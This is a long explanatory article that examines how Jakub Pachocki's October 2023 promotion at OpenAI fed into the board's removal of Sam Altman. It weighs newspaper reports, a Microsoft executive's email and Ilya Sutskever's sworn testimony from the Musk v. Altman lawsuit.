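# The dispute over Jakub Pachocki's promotion and its part in Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI in November 2023

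## Who were the people involved, and what happened in November 2023?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six board members removed Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its co-founders. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had reached an agreement to return. One of the four directors was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. About a month before the vote, Altman had promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to Sutskever's level, and reporters soon described that promotion as part of the reason for the firing.

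### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders had decided that a charity alone could not raise enough money or attract enough researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In 2019 they added a for-profit arm. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, which gave it a minority stake in the business but no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled it.

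That board belonged to the nonprofit and controlled the rest of OpenAI, including the choice of chief executive. In its announcement of Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and added that the independent directors held no equity. This was unusual for a company then worth tens of billions of dollars. Large investors in a start-up normally expect a say in whether the chief executive stays, but OpenAI's investors had no vote. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to shareholders.

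Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was the company's president and chairman of the board. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

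OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning. The board had six members, so removing Altman required four votes, one more than the three independent directors had. Assuming that neither Altman nor Brockman would have voted for it, the fourth vote had to come from Sutskever. But Sutskever also needed all three independent directors, so one director's reasons for voting to remove Altman cannot explain the whole decision.

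The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority would have taken five votes. Three of them (the venture capitalists Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and the former congressman Will Hurd) left during the year, and nobody had replaced them by November.

### The researchers and the chief technology officer

Sutskever made his name with research on neural networks, the trainable models behind nearly all current AI, first at the University of Toronto and then at the Google Brain laboratory. Metz (2024) recounts in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Elon Musk, a fellow co-founder of OpenAI, recruited him to the new organisation, where he started as research director. By 2023 Sutskever was both chief scientist and a board member. Altman, as chief executive, could decide how much authority Sutskever had inside the company, while Sutskever could vote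 on whether Altman kept his job.

Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017 with a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University. He led two projects central to the company's reputation, OpenAI Five and GPT-4. OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 largely by playing against itself, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI (2024) also credits Pachocki with fundamental research in large-scale reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results) and with refocusing the company on "scaling deep learning systems", which means improving models chiefly by training larger ones on more computing power. Altman promoted him to director of research in October 2023.

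Szymon Sidor worked with Pachocki on both projects. He had been at OpenAI longer than Pachocki, about seven years by the time Altman was fired, and the press described him as a senior researcher. His entry in The Org's staff directory, *Szymon Sidor*, lists "Rapid Lead" among his past posts. Rapid was the training system OpenAI used for the Dota 2 work.

The two men were also close to the research that OpenAI would next depend on. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes a mid-2023 project called "RLSlow". Its first results persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He and "Szymon", almost certainly Sidor, spent that night at the office, trying to take in the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Pachocki wrote this three years later, when reasoning models had already succeeded,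 so hindsight may have influenced his account. Still, it places him at the centre of OpenAI's most promising research some months before his promotion.

Mira Murati was the chief technology officer. She had spent five years on the leadership team and, according to the board's announcement, already led the company's "research, product, and safety functions".

### From the firing to the return

Altman learned of his removal on a video call at about noon, Pacific time, on 17 November. Within half an hour, Sutskever had told Brockman the news on a second call. The directors announced the decision publicly shortly afterwards. They wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this hindered the board's work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example of him being less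 than candid. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chairmanship but remain president, reporting to the chief executive.

Brockman did not accept these terms and quit later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. The Information reported that on Friday night, within hours of Altman's removal, three researchers told associates that they had resigned too: Pachocki, the director of research; Sidor; and Aleksander Madry, who headed a team that evaluated potential risks from AI. At a company-wide meeting, Sutskever defended Altman's removal and rejected the suggestion that it had been a hostile takeover.

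By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. They agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the third person to run OpenAI in three days. Microsoft then offered to have Altman lead a new AI research team there, with Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Madry joining him.

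This gave the rest of the staff another place to work. On Monday 20 November they circulated a letter threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board stepped down and reversed its decision. By the end of the day 747 of about 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other accounts put the number at 745, and both figures are about 97% of the company.

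Sutskever was one of them. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that Monday in a public statement that Fortune (2023) quoted. He said he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. By signing, he called for the resignation of a board on which he still sat, three days after he had supplied the fourth vote to remove Altman. Only the three independent directors still supported the decision.

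Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023). Many accounts date his return to Wednesday the 22nd, when most of the world read about it. Altman was formally reinstated on 29 November (Metz, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, 2023).

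The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the firing who kept a seat. The other three, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not initially return to the board. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer. Altman and Taylor laid out these terms in messages to staff. Altman thanked "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" for rejoining and wrote that Murati would go back to being chief technology officer. He told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. He also wrote that he felt "zero ill will" toward Sutskever and that the two were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at the company.

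The agreement also provided for an outside review of what had happened, and Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 the firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI did not release a written report of the review.

### What became of them

Sutskever never returned to a settled role at OpenAI. On 14 May 2024, six months after the firing, the company announced his departure and named Pachocki as his successor. In his message to staff, Altman called each of them "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". Sutskever wrote that he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. The project, revealed in June 2024, was Safe Superintelligence, a company he founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a safe superintelligence as its only product.

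Pachocki was still chief scientist in September 2026, when he signed *An Alien Mind* with that title. The Org, a directory, listed Sidor as a Technical Fellow in mid-2025, but such directories can be out of date, so the listing is weak evidence of where he works in late 2026. Altman still runs OpenAI, with Brockman as president. Murati left in September 2024 and later founded her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

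### The lawsuit that opened the files

Much of what the public now knows about these events comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that was not about Altman's removal. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, after the other founders refused him control. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, claiming that they had abandoned the charity's founding mission and enriched themselves through its for-profit arm. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported the creation of a for-profit arm and was now trying to damage a competitor to xAI, the AI company he had founded before he sued.

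The 2023 firing was relevant to the case because it raised the question of whether Altman could be trusted with the charity's mission. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition in 2025, and he gave further sworn testimony in 2026. The lawsuit also made internal emails and memos public, including a long document criticising Altman that Sutskever had sent to the independent directors before the vote.

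The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was free to reject the verdict but agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

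The case ended on a question of timing, so the jury's verdict did not address Musk's accusations about the charity or settle whose account of November 2023 was right. The witnesses testified under oath, which gave them a reason to be careful, but readers of the transcripts have to weigh the testimony for themselves.

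## What was reported about Pachocki's promotion?

Much of the first coverage attributed the firing to a dispute over safety. On 17 November, The Information's *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* (2023) reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The Information treated the resignations of Pachocki, Sidor and Madry that night as further evidence of "long-simmering divisions" over safety practices.

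Another explanation began to circulate the same weekend, that Sutskever had turned to the board after losing ground inside the company. The journalist Kara Swisher wrote that her sources placed him at the centre of events, after growing tension with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence". *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog's running digest of the coverage, preserves her post. Swisher did not mention Pachocki. Over the next five weeks, other reporters added his name, his new rank and Sutskever's reaction, nearly always citing anonymous sources.

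### A smaller job for Sutskever

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) gave the most specific account on the first day. It reported that Sutskever's responsibilities had shrunk about a month before the firing, which reflected friction between him and both Altman and Brockman, and that he later appealed to the board and won over some members, including Toner. The article did not name Pachocki or list the duties Sutskever had lost. It also gave no source for this passage, although it cited "a person with direct knowledge" for the clashes over safety and commercial speed.

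Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) repeated the passage almost word for word, changing "a month ago" to "in October". It is better sourced on other matters, but on this point the two articles amount to a single unattributed report.

The New York Times identified Pachocki by name in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. It reported that he had become director of research "in recent weeks". Two people familiar with the matter said he had previously ranked below Sutskever and was now at the same level. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he was increasingly worried that OpenAI's technology could be dangerous and that Altman was paying too little attention to the risk. Two of the three added that Sutskever objected to what he saw as his diminished role.

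The Times reported Pachocki's promotion and Sutskever's diminished role in the same article, but did not say that one had led to the other. The November sources said Sutskever had grievances about both safety and his own position, but did not indicate which mattered more to him. Later reporters connected his anger to the promotion.

### Talk of quitting

In December, the Times published a much longer reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people, available in the Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The article reported that Altman promoted "another OpenAI researcher" to Sutskever's level in October, and that Sutskever saw this as a slight. It did not name the researcher, but the month and rank fit Pachocki. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that Sutskever then told several directors he might quit, and that the board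 took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman.

Sutskever's lawyer replied that it was "categorically false" that Sutskever had threatened to quit. In the words the Times printed, the lawyer did not dispute that Sutskever resented the promotion or that he had complained to directors. Telling a colleague that you might leave is different from threatening to leave unless you get your way, so the two anonymous sources could have been reporting how the directors heard a remark that Sutskever did not mean as a threat. One side may also have been wrong.

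If the Times's sources were right, the promotion directly affected the board's choices, because the directors believed they might lose Sutskever, their chief scientist, if they kept Altman as chief executive. This is a stronger claim than saying Sutskever was hurt. It relies on two unnamed sources, and an on-the-record denial contradicts it.

### A slight, or part of a pattern?

The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever had a different complaint. *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, published on 24 December 2023, named Pachocki and reported that his promotion had upset Sutskever. But Sutskever told his fellow directors that the episode fitted a long-running pattern of Altman setting employees against one another or promising the same resources and responsibilities to two executives at once, which produced conflicts. The Journal attributed this to an unspecified number of "people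 familiar with the matter".

According to the Times, Sutskever was angry about his rank. The Journal reported that he was using the promotion as an example of how Altman managed people, and that he also gave directors roughly 20 cases in which he believed Altman had misled executives over the years. Sutskever could have had both motives, since someone who loses authority to a colleague has a reason to resent it and is also well placed to notice if the chief executive has promised both of them the same job. The difference matters more for the independent directors, who had little reason to remove a chief executive over one scientist's pride but a much better reason to worry about one who habitually misled his staff.

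An earlier report gives the Journal's version some support. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* quotes the journalist Kali Hays, who had reported by 22 November that Sutskever had offered employees two explanations for the firing, which he said came from the board. One was that Altman had given two people at OpenAI the same project, and the other was that he had given two directors different opinions about a member of staff. Hays had this from one person, who named neither the project nor the people assigned to it, so the first explanation may not have been about Pachocki. Still, it closely resembles the complaint that the Journal described a month later. Hays reported that employees found both explanations baffling, which is understandable if all they heard was that two people had been working on the same thing.

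Altman's own description of his management is also close to the complaint. He has said he runs OpenAI in a "dynamic" way, which the Journal explained as sometimes giving people temporary leadership roles and later hiring others for the job. Altman regarded this as flexibility, but the person who was replaced could easily have seen it as a broken promise. Sutskever's lawyer, Alex Weingarten, told the Journal that some accounts of his client's actions were inaccurate, but did not say which.

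More evidence of a pattern appeared in 2025, when the Journal published what appears to be an extract from *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. According to The Decoder's summary, *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Murati and Sutskever had spent months collecting evidence about Altman's management, including instances of his playing employees against each other and bypassing safety protocols. Another summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, adds Toner to those who documented his behaviour. Nobody in this reporting suggests that Murati was competing with Pachocki for rank, so if she made the same complaint about Altman, it did not come only from Sutskever, whom Pachocki had caught up with.

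### Kevin Scott's explanation

The fullest early account of the promotion came from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. On 19 November he emailed colleagues to explain Altman's firing, mainly for the benefit of Microsoft's head of communications. The email became public through *Musk v. Altman*.

One of the two causes Scott gave for the conflict between Sutskever and Altman was competition for computing power. The researchers needed processors to train new models, while the teams behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products needed them to serve customers. Later reporting makes this plausible. The Journal found that Altman moved computing resources between teams with little warning. Jan Leike had led OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. After leaving in 2024, he complained that the team had had to fight for computing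 resources, according to The Decoder. Sutskever had helped set up that team in July 2023, so he had an interest in how processors were divided that had nothing to do with Pachocki.

In Scott's view, the other cause was Pachocki's success. Pachocki had solved a research problem that Sutskever had not been able to, and Sutskever took the promotion very hard. Scott thought Altman had made the right choice.

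There are reasons to give Scott's explanation a lot of weight. He is a named executive, and he wrote it during the weekend of the crisis, before the long newspaper reconstructions of December and before Musk sued. He was writing privately to colleagues who needed to understand what had happened.

But Scott did not work at OpenAI, and he presented the explanation as his understanding of events, not as something he had witnessed. According to the Star-Advertiser article, Microsoft knew little at first. Scott learned of the firing when Murati called him minutes before the announcement. Nadella then asked Murati for the board's reasons, and she had none to give. D'Angelo told Nadella that there was nothing nefarious behind the decision but otherwise spoke in generalities. By Saturday Murati was at Altman's house with his supporters. So Scott's view of Sutskever's feelings probably came from people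 on Altman's side of the dispute, either directly or through someone else. Altman already had a similar theory. The Journal reported that on the day he was fired, he told Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, that the cause might be Sutskever's complaints or a dispute with Toner.

An account in which the chief executive makes a sound appointment and a disappointed colleague takes revenge would also have suited Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor and wanted to keep working with Altman. Scott was giving this account to someone whose job was to shape what Microsoft told the press. Scott may still be right, but his praise for the promotion is an interested party's opinion, and his description of Sutskever's feelings is second-hand.

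Scott's agreement with the newspapers is weak corroboration. Bloomberg had published the story of Sutskever's reduced responsibilities two days before Scott wrote, and he may have read it or spoken to the same people as the reporters.

### When it happened, and what changed

The reports mostly agree on the date of the promotion, but not closely enough to establish the order of events. In November, the Times wrote that the promotion had happened "in recent weeks", and it later dated it to October. Counting back a month from Bloomberg's first article dates the cut in Sutskever's responsibilities to around 17 October. The Journal placed his anger over Pachocki in "early fall".

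The Journal also reported that Sutskever approached some directors in early October to recommend that they fire Altman. If Altman promoted Pachocki in the middle of the month, the promotion could not have prompted that recommendation unless Sutskever knew it was coming, although it might have hardened his view. If Altman promoted him at the very start of October or earlier, the promotion could have been the trigger. Bloomberg placed Sutskever's loss of responsibilities before his appeal to the board, but gave no exact dates. The Times complicated the sequence further in December by reporting that Sutskever and the independent directors had been talking behind Altman's back "for months".

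On balance, the newspaper reports suggest more strongly that the promotion aggravated an existing conflict than that it started one. Sutskever reportedly took roughly 20 examples to the directors, covering a period of years, so most of them must have predated the promotion even if it came before he approached the directors.

Pachocki's new authority is also somewhat unclear. The Times's sources said he rose to Sutskever's level, while Sutskever remained chief scientist. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever lost responsibilities, but never tied this to Pachocki, and some of the loss could have followed from Sutskever's own move towards the safety team he had set up in July. Pachocki's promotion need not have reduced Sutskever's role, but a new director of research would presumably have taken over some research decisions from the chief scientist. Two people at the same level could each have believed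 those decisions were theirs, which would fit the complaint in the Journal. No reporter published a list of who was in charge of what before and after October.

The reporting is weakest on Sidor's part in the promotion. The Bloomberg, Times and Journal articles describe no new title or enlarged role for him. The Times called him a senior researcher and an ally of Altman. When The Information reported the resignations, it identified Pachocki by his post and Sidor only by his seven years at the company. At the end of November, Gizmodo described both men as senior researchers "on Sutskever's team", which seems inconsistent with the Times's report that Pachocki was by then Sutskever's equal. Gizmodo may just have worded this loosely.

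Both men had worked with Brockman, the company's president, on the Dota 2 project, according to *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023), a note on their resignations. By promoting Pachocki, Altman gave more authority to someone who had worked closely with Brockman, which may help explain why Swisher and Bloomberg described Sutskever as being at odds with Brockman as well as Altman. Reporters in 2023 did not say whether Sutskever saw the promotion that way.

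### Who deserved credit for Q*?

Whether the promotion was fair depends partly on who had done the research. The dispute over credit centres on Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that OpenAI had built before the firing and that the public learned about on 22 November. Palazzolo explained in *Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI* that a technical breakthrough had allowed senior researchers to build a model that could solve maths problems it had not seen before, which was difficult for AI models at the time. Some reporters linked Q* to the firing through a warning letter that staff had reportedly sent to the board.

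The Information named Pachocki and Sidor as the builders of Q*, as Gizmodo noted, but it credited Sutskever's earlier work as the basis for the model. This suggests that Sutskever found the underlying method and the two younger researchers turned it into a working system. In Scott's account, which was much less generous to Sutskever, Pachocki succeeded at something that Sutskever had tried and failed to do.

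Scott may have meant a different piece of research. If he meant Q*, the two accounts do not necessarily contradict each other, because a researcher can produce an important idea and then fail to make it work. "Solved" in Scott's version could refer to making the idea work, and "basis" in The Information's to the idea itself. Pachocki's recollection of working with "Szymon" on reasoning models in mid-2023 supports the view that the two men did much of the practical work that summer, but it does not establish where the original idea came from.

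The people who spoke to reporters had reasons to favour one version or the other. If Q* rested on Sutskever's ideas, he could fairly have felt that Altman was rewarding someone else for finishing his work. But if Pachocki had succeeded where Sutskever had failed, Altman was doing a chief executive's job by giving more authority to the researcher who was getting results. Outsiders would need the project's internal records, or detailed testimony from the researchers, to decide between the two versions. Sutskever's research record was not in doubt in either case. The Journal credited him with directing the advances in language models that helped to make ChatGPT possible. Pachocki's work on GPT-4 gave him a strong claim to promotion even without Q*.

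## What did Sutskever say about the dispute under oath?

Sutskever testified about Altman's removal twice, in a deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025 and at the trial in May 2026. The deposition has more detail on the quarrel over Pachocki, because a lawyer asked him about it directly. The published version, *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, is a plain-text copy that someone posted online for discussion, and it has only 27 of at least 353 pages. Steven Molo questioned him for Musk and Sarah Eddy for OpenAI, while his own lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected often. Eddy remarked that her questions about Pachocki returned to a subject already examined that day, so the missing pages may contain more about it.

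### How the Altman memo came about

Sutskever testified that he first discussed Altman's conduct with the independent directors, who then asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three, and he could not remember when. He responded with the 52-page Altman memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this was his view at the time and that he had already told the directors so. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

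Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in an email set to disappear, because he worried about a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

Sutskever also sent the board the Brockman memo, a similar document criticising OpenAI's president. The published pages of the deposition do not give its length or contents. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy but Musk's lawyers did not, and the day ended with an argument over whether Musk's lawyers had asked for one.

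Much of the Altman memo was second-hand. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The DSB was the internal body that reviewed OpenAI's models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

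Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He never asked Lightcap about it. When Eddy asked why he had not checked a similar claim about Brockman's past with Brockman, Sutskever replied that it had not occurred to him. He said he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

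### What the memo said about Pachocki

Eddy called one part of the memo "the Jakub story". In its opening lines, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, undermining Murati and Sutskever, and pitting Pachocki against Sutskever. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever replied that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things" about how OpenAI would be run.

That is Sutskever's whole account of the episode in the published pages. He gave no dates, did not quote Altman, and did not say whether Altman had promised both men the same job. Eddy then asked whether he had perceived the conflicting statements as lying. Agnolucci objected, and Sutskever never answered. The question was fair, because a chief executive can tell two people different things by changing his mind, or be so vague that each hears what he wants to hear. Sutskever described the inconsistency but did not show that Altman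 intended to deceive anyone.

Still, this charge has a better foundation than most of the others the lawyers raised, because Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him. But to know that Altman had told Pachocki something different, he had to hear it from Pachocki or someone else, or see it in writing, and the published pages do not identify his source.

Murati is included among those undermined. She already led research, among other things, so if Altman settled with Pachocki and Sutskever separately who would direct research, he may have been going around her as well. The opening lines also include an unexplained question, "Joint work with Greg and Jakub?" It suggests that Sutskever saw Brockman as part of the episode, so the Brockman memo may contain more about it.

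Agnolucci, Sutskever's lawyer, objected that the reasons for Altman's removal "have been made clear" and that the questions were about "granular details of examples". Her objection is poor evidence of how much the Pachocki episode mattered to Sutskever, though it suggests the episode was a minor example of a larger complaint. Sutskever did not testify to that himself, and Agnolucci was trying to end a long day of questioning. She had also made much the same objection to questions about where the directors lived and about a dispute from years earlier.

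Judging by the memo's page numbers, the Pachocki dispute seems to have been more than a passing example. The lawyers referred to pages by the numbers stamped on the exhibit, and Eddy identified 529 as the second page. The Pachocki section begins at 548, the 21st of 52 pages. The next section she turned to, on Altman's alleged retaliation against Murati, begins at 564. If no other section came between them, the Pachocki material filled 16 pages, nearly a third of the memo. That is an upper limit, because Eddy may have skipped a section, and screenshots take up a lot of room.

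### When did he first want Altman gone?

Eddy asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. Sutskever objected to the word "planning", because for a long time removal had not been feasible. Eddy then asked how long he had been considering it, and Sutskever answered, "At least a year."

He repeated this at the trial on 11 May 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he confirmed that he had been thinking about taking action for at least a year before the vote, and had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". That dates the idea to November 2022 or earlier. Altman promoted Pachocki in October 2023, about eleven months later. GPT-4, which greatly raised Pachocki's standing, was not released until March 2023. If Sutskever's testimony is accurate, his wish to remove Altman cannot have begun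 with the promotion.

Reuters also reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. This is harder to reconcile with his deposition, in which he said that he wrote the memo because the directors asked for screenshots, and that he got most of them from Murati. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* described the same testimony more modestly, saying he had thought about his concerns for about a year. The explanation that best fits both the deposition and this testimony is that he thought about his concerns for about a year and wrote the memo late in that period.

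The memo also included even older material. Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. The memo listed the episode as "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". So Sutskever had a complaint from years before Pachocki's promotion that was very similar to his complaint about Pachocki and also concerned control of research.

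An email from September 2017 shows that Sutskever had doubts about Altman even earlier. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes Sutskever and Brockman telling Altman that they had not been "able to fully trust your judgements" during negotiations over OpenAI's future. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. The email is useful evidence because the 2023 firing could not have influenced it. But Brockman shared these doubts and still resigned in protest when Altman was removed six years later, so early distrust was not enough on its own to turn a colleague against Altman.

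Sutskever had long wanted Altman removed, but said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He said a series of quick departures in 2023 had brought this about. A count by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #12* supports this account. It lists five Altman loyalists on the nine-member board at the start of the year, which left Sutskever and the three independent directors one vote short of a majority. Once any two of the three departing members had left, those four were a majority of seven.

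The departures explain why removal became possible in 2023, but not why Sutskever approached the directors that autumn. The promotion could have led him to act on his wish to remove Altman, or it could have strengthened a decision he had nearly made.

### The approach to Toner

Toner has testified that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever raising his concerns with her (Fortune, 2026). In his deposition, Sutskever agreed that he had not dealt with her often in 2023 before they discussed Altman's management. The published pages do not give the date of that conversation.

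Sutskever's call with Toner probably took place in September or the first days of October 2023. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, summarising the account by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, describes a rare call in which Sutskever avoided stating his views and suggested that Toner talk to Murati. He made the call not long after the board found out that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. A director had first heard of a problem with the fund in the summer of 2023, and the board took months to learn who owned it, so a call before September is unlikely. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever recommended Altman's dismissal to directors in early October, and he presumably hinted at his views before making that recommendation.

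If Sutskever's responsibilities shrank in mid-October, as Bloomberg's reporting implies, he called Toner before he lost any formal authority. This weakens the case that the promotion triggered the call, unless he already knew what Altman intended. The news about the fund is another possible trigger, because it gave Sutskever reason to think the directors would listen.

Sutskever's testimony about Toner is hard to reconcile with a year of patient waiting. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and testified that he had expressed support for it "at least at one point" but that he did not remember the specifics. Yet Toner was one of the directors he was relying on. He may have been hiding his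 intentions from Altman, or he may have been less sure of them than "at least a year" suggests.

### Was the quarrel with Pachocki older than the promotion?

Hagey's reporting gives a different chronology. According to Mowshowitz's summary of her 2025 Journal article, Altman promised both Pachocki and Sutskever that they could direct the company's research, and "this was when Sutskever started looking to replace Altman".

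Mowshowitz's account summarizes another writer's reporting, and he is open about thinking that Altman deserved to lose his job. The account may also be consistent with the testimony, since someone can consider an idea for months and start looking for a way to carry it out only after a new provocation.

But according to the summary, OpenAI lost months of productivity because of the competing promises. The firing came less than seven weeks after the beginning of October, so if those months came before Altman's removal, the promises came before the promotion. In that case, the contest had already been running for some time when Altman formally settled it in October, in Pachocki's favour or at least as a tie.

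The timing is strong evidence against the promotion as the origin of Sutskever's wish to remove Altman, but much weaker evidence against a longer rivalry with Pachocki as one of its sources. The published testimony does not include a start date for that rivalry, and I would not date it as far back as 2022 without evidence.

### Wounded standing or evidence of dishonesty?

In his email, Kevin Scott attributed the episode to Sutskever's pride, as did some press accounts. In the memo, Sutskever presented it as proof that Altman lied. These accounts address different questions, how Sutskever felt and what Altman did, although they are usually presented as rival explanations.

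If Altman did let each man believe he would direct research, Sutskever would have learned from the promotion that he had lost ground and had been misled about it. He would have had good reason to be hurt, and that would not make his complaint false. But even if the complaint was true, he may not have acted purely on principle. He might have been just as upset if Altman had told him plainly in the summer that Pachocki was going to share his level, though he would then have had no lie to report.

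The rest of the memo helps a little in judging the balance. If Sutskever had cared only about rank, he would have had little reason to include the alleged lie to Murati about the safety review, or the claim that Altman had set her against Daniela Amodei, another future founder of Anthropic, since neither affected his position. But he was building a case for directors who had asked for evidence, and Murati supplied most of the screenshots. The memo's breadth shows that he believed in a pattern, but not which part of it angered him most. A further clue is that the two episodes in which the memo names him as a party, with Amodei and with Pachocki, were both about who would control research.

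At the trial, he described his motive in general terms. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as saying that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help a company reach "any grand goal". Reuters reported that he included the creation of safe AGI among those goals. He confirmed that the conduct he objected to included pitting executives against one another. Neither outlet reported him mentioning Pachocki during his hour or so on the stand.

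He also said he had felt "a great deal of ownership of OpenAI" and had put his life into it. People who feel that way about a company are likely to care about both how it is run and their own place in it, and may not be able to separate the two.

Sutskever changed sides three days after the firing, but that does not settle the matter either. He told the court that he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed, which explains why he would accept Altman back without withdrawing the accusations. Under oath, he criticized the board's process, saying that it was rushed, that the directors were inexperienced and, at trial, that they had received poor legal advice.

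### How reliable is he?

Sutskever testified nearly two years after the events, and his memory had obvious gaps. He could not recall when the directors asked for evidence, what D'Angelo had said, or which board members had left, although he had been waiting for those departures. His estimate that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" may also be imprecise. But even if he had been considering it for only six months, he would have started around May 2023, well before the promotion.

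Sutskever also had a financial stake in OpenAI, which he acknowledged at the deposition, but on Agnolucci's instruction he would not say how large it was. At the trial he put it at about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he had received no bills and did not know who else would be paying them. Because of the stake, Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness, which would have let them question him more aggressively. The judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway.

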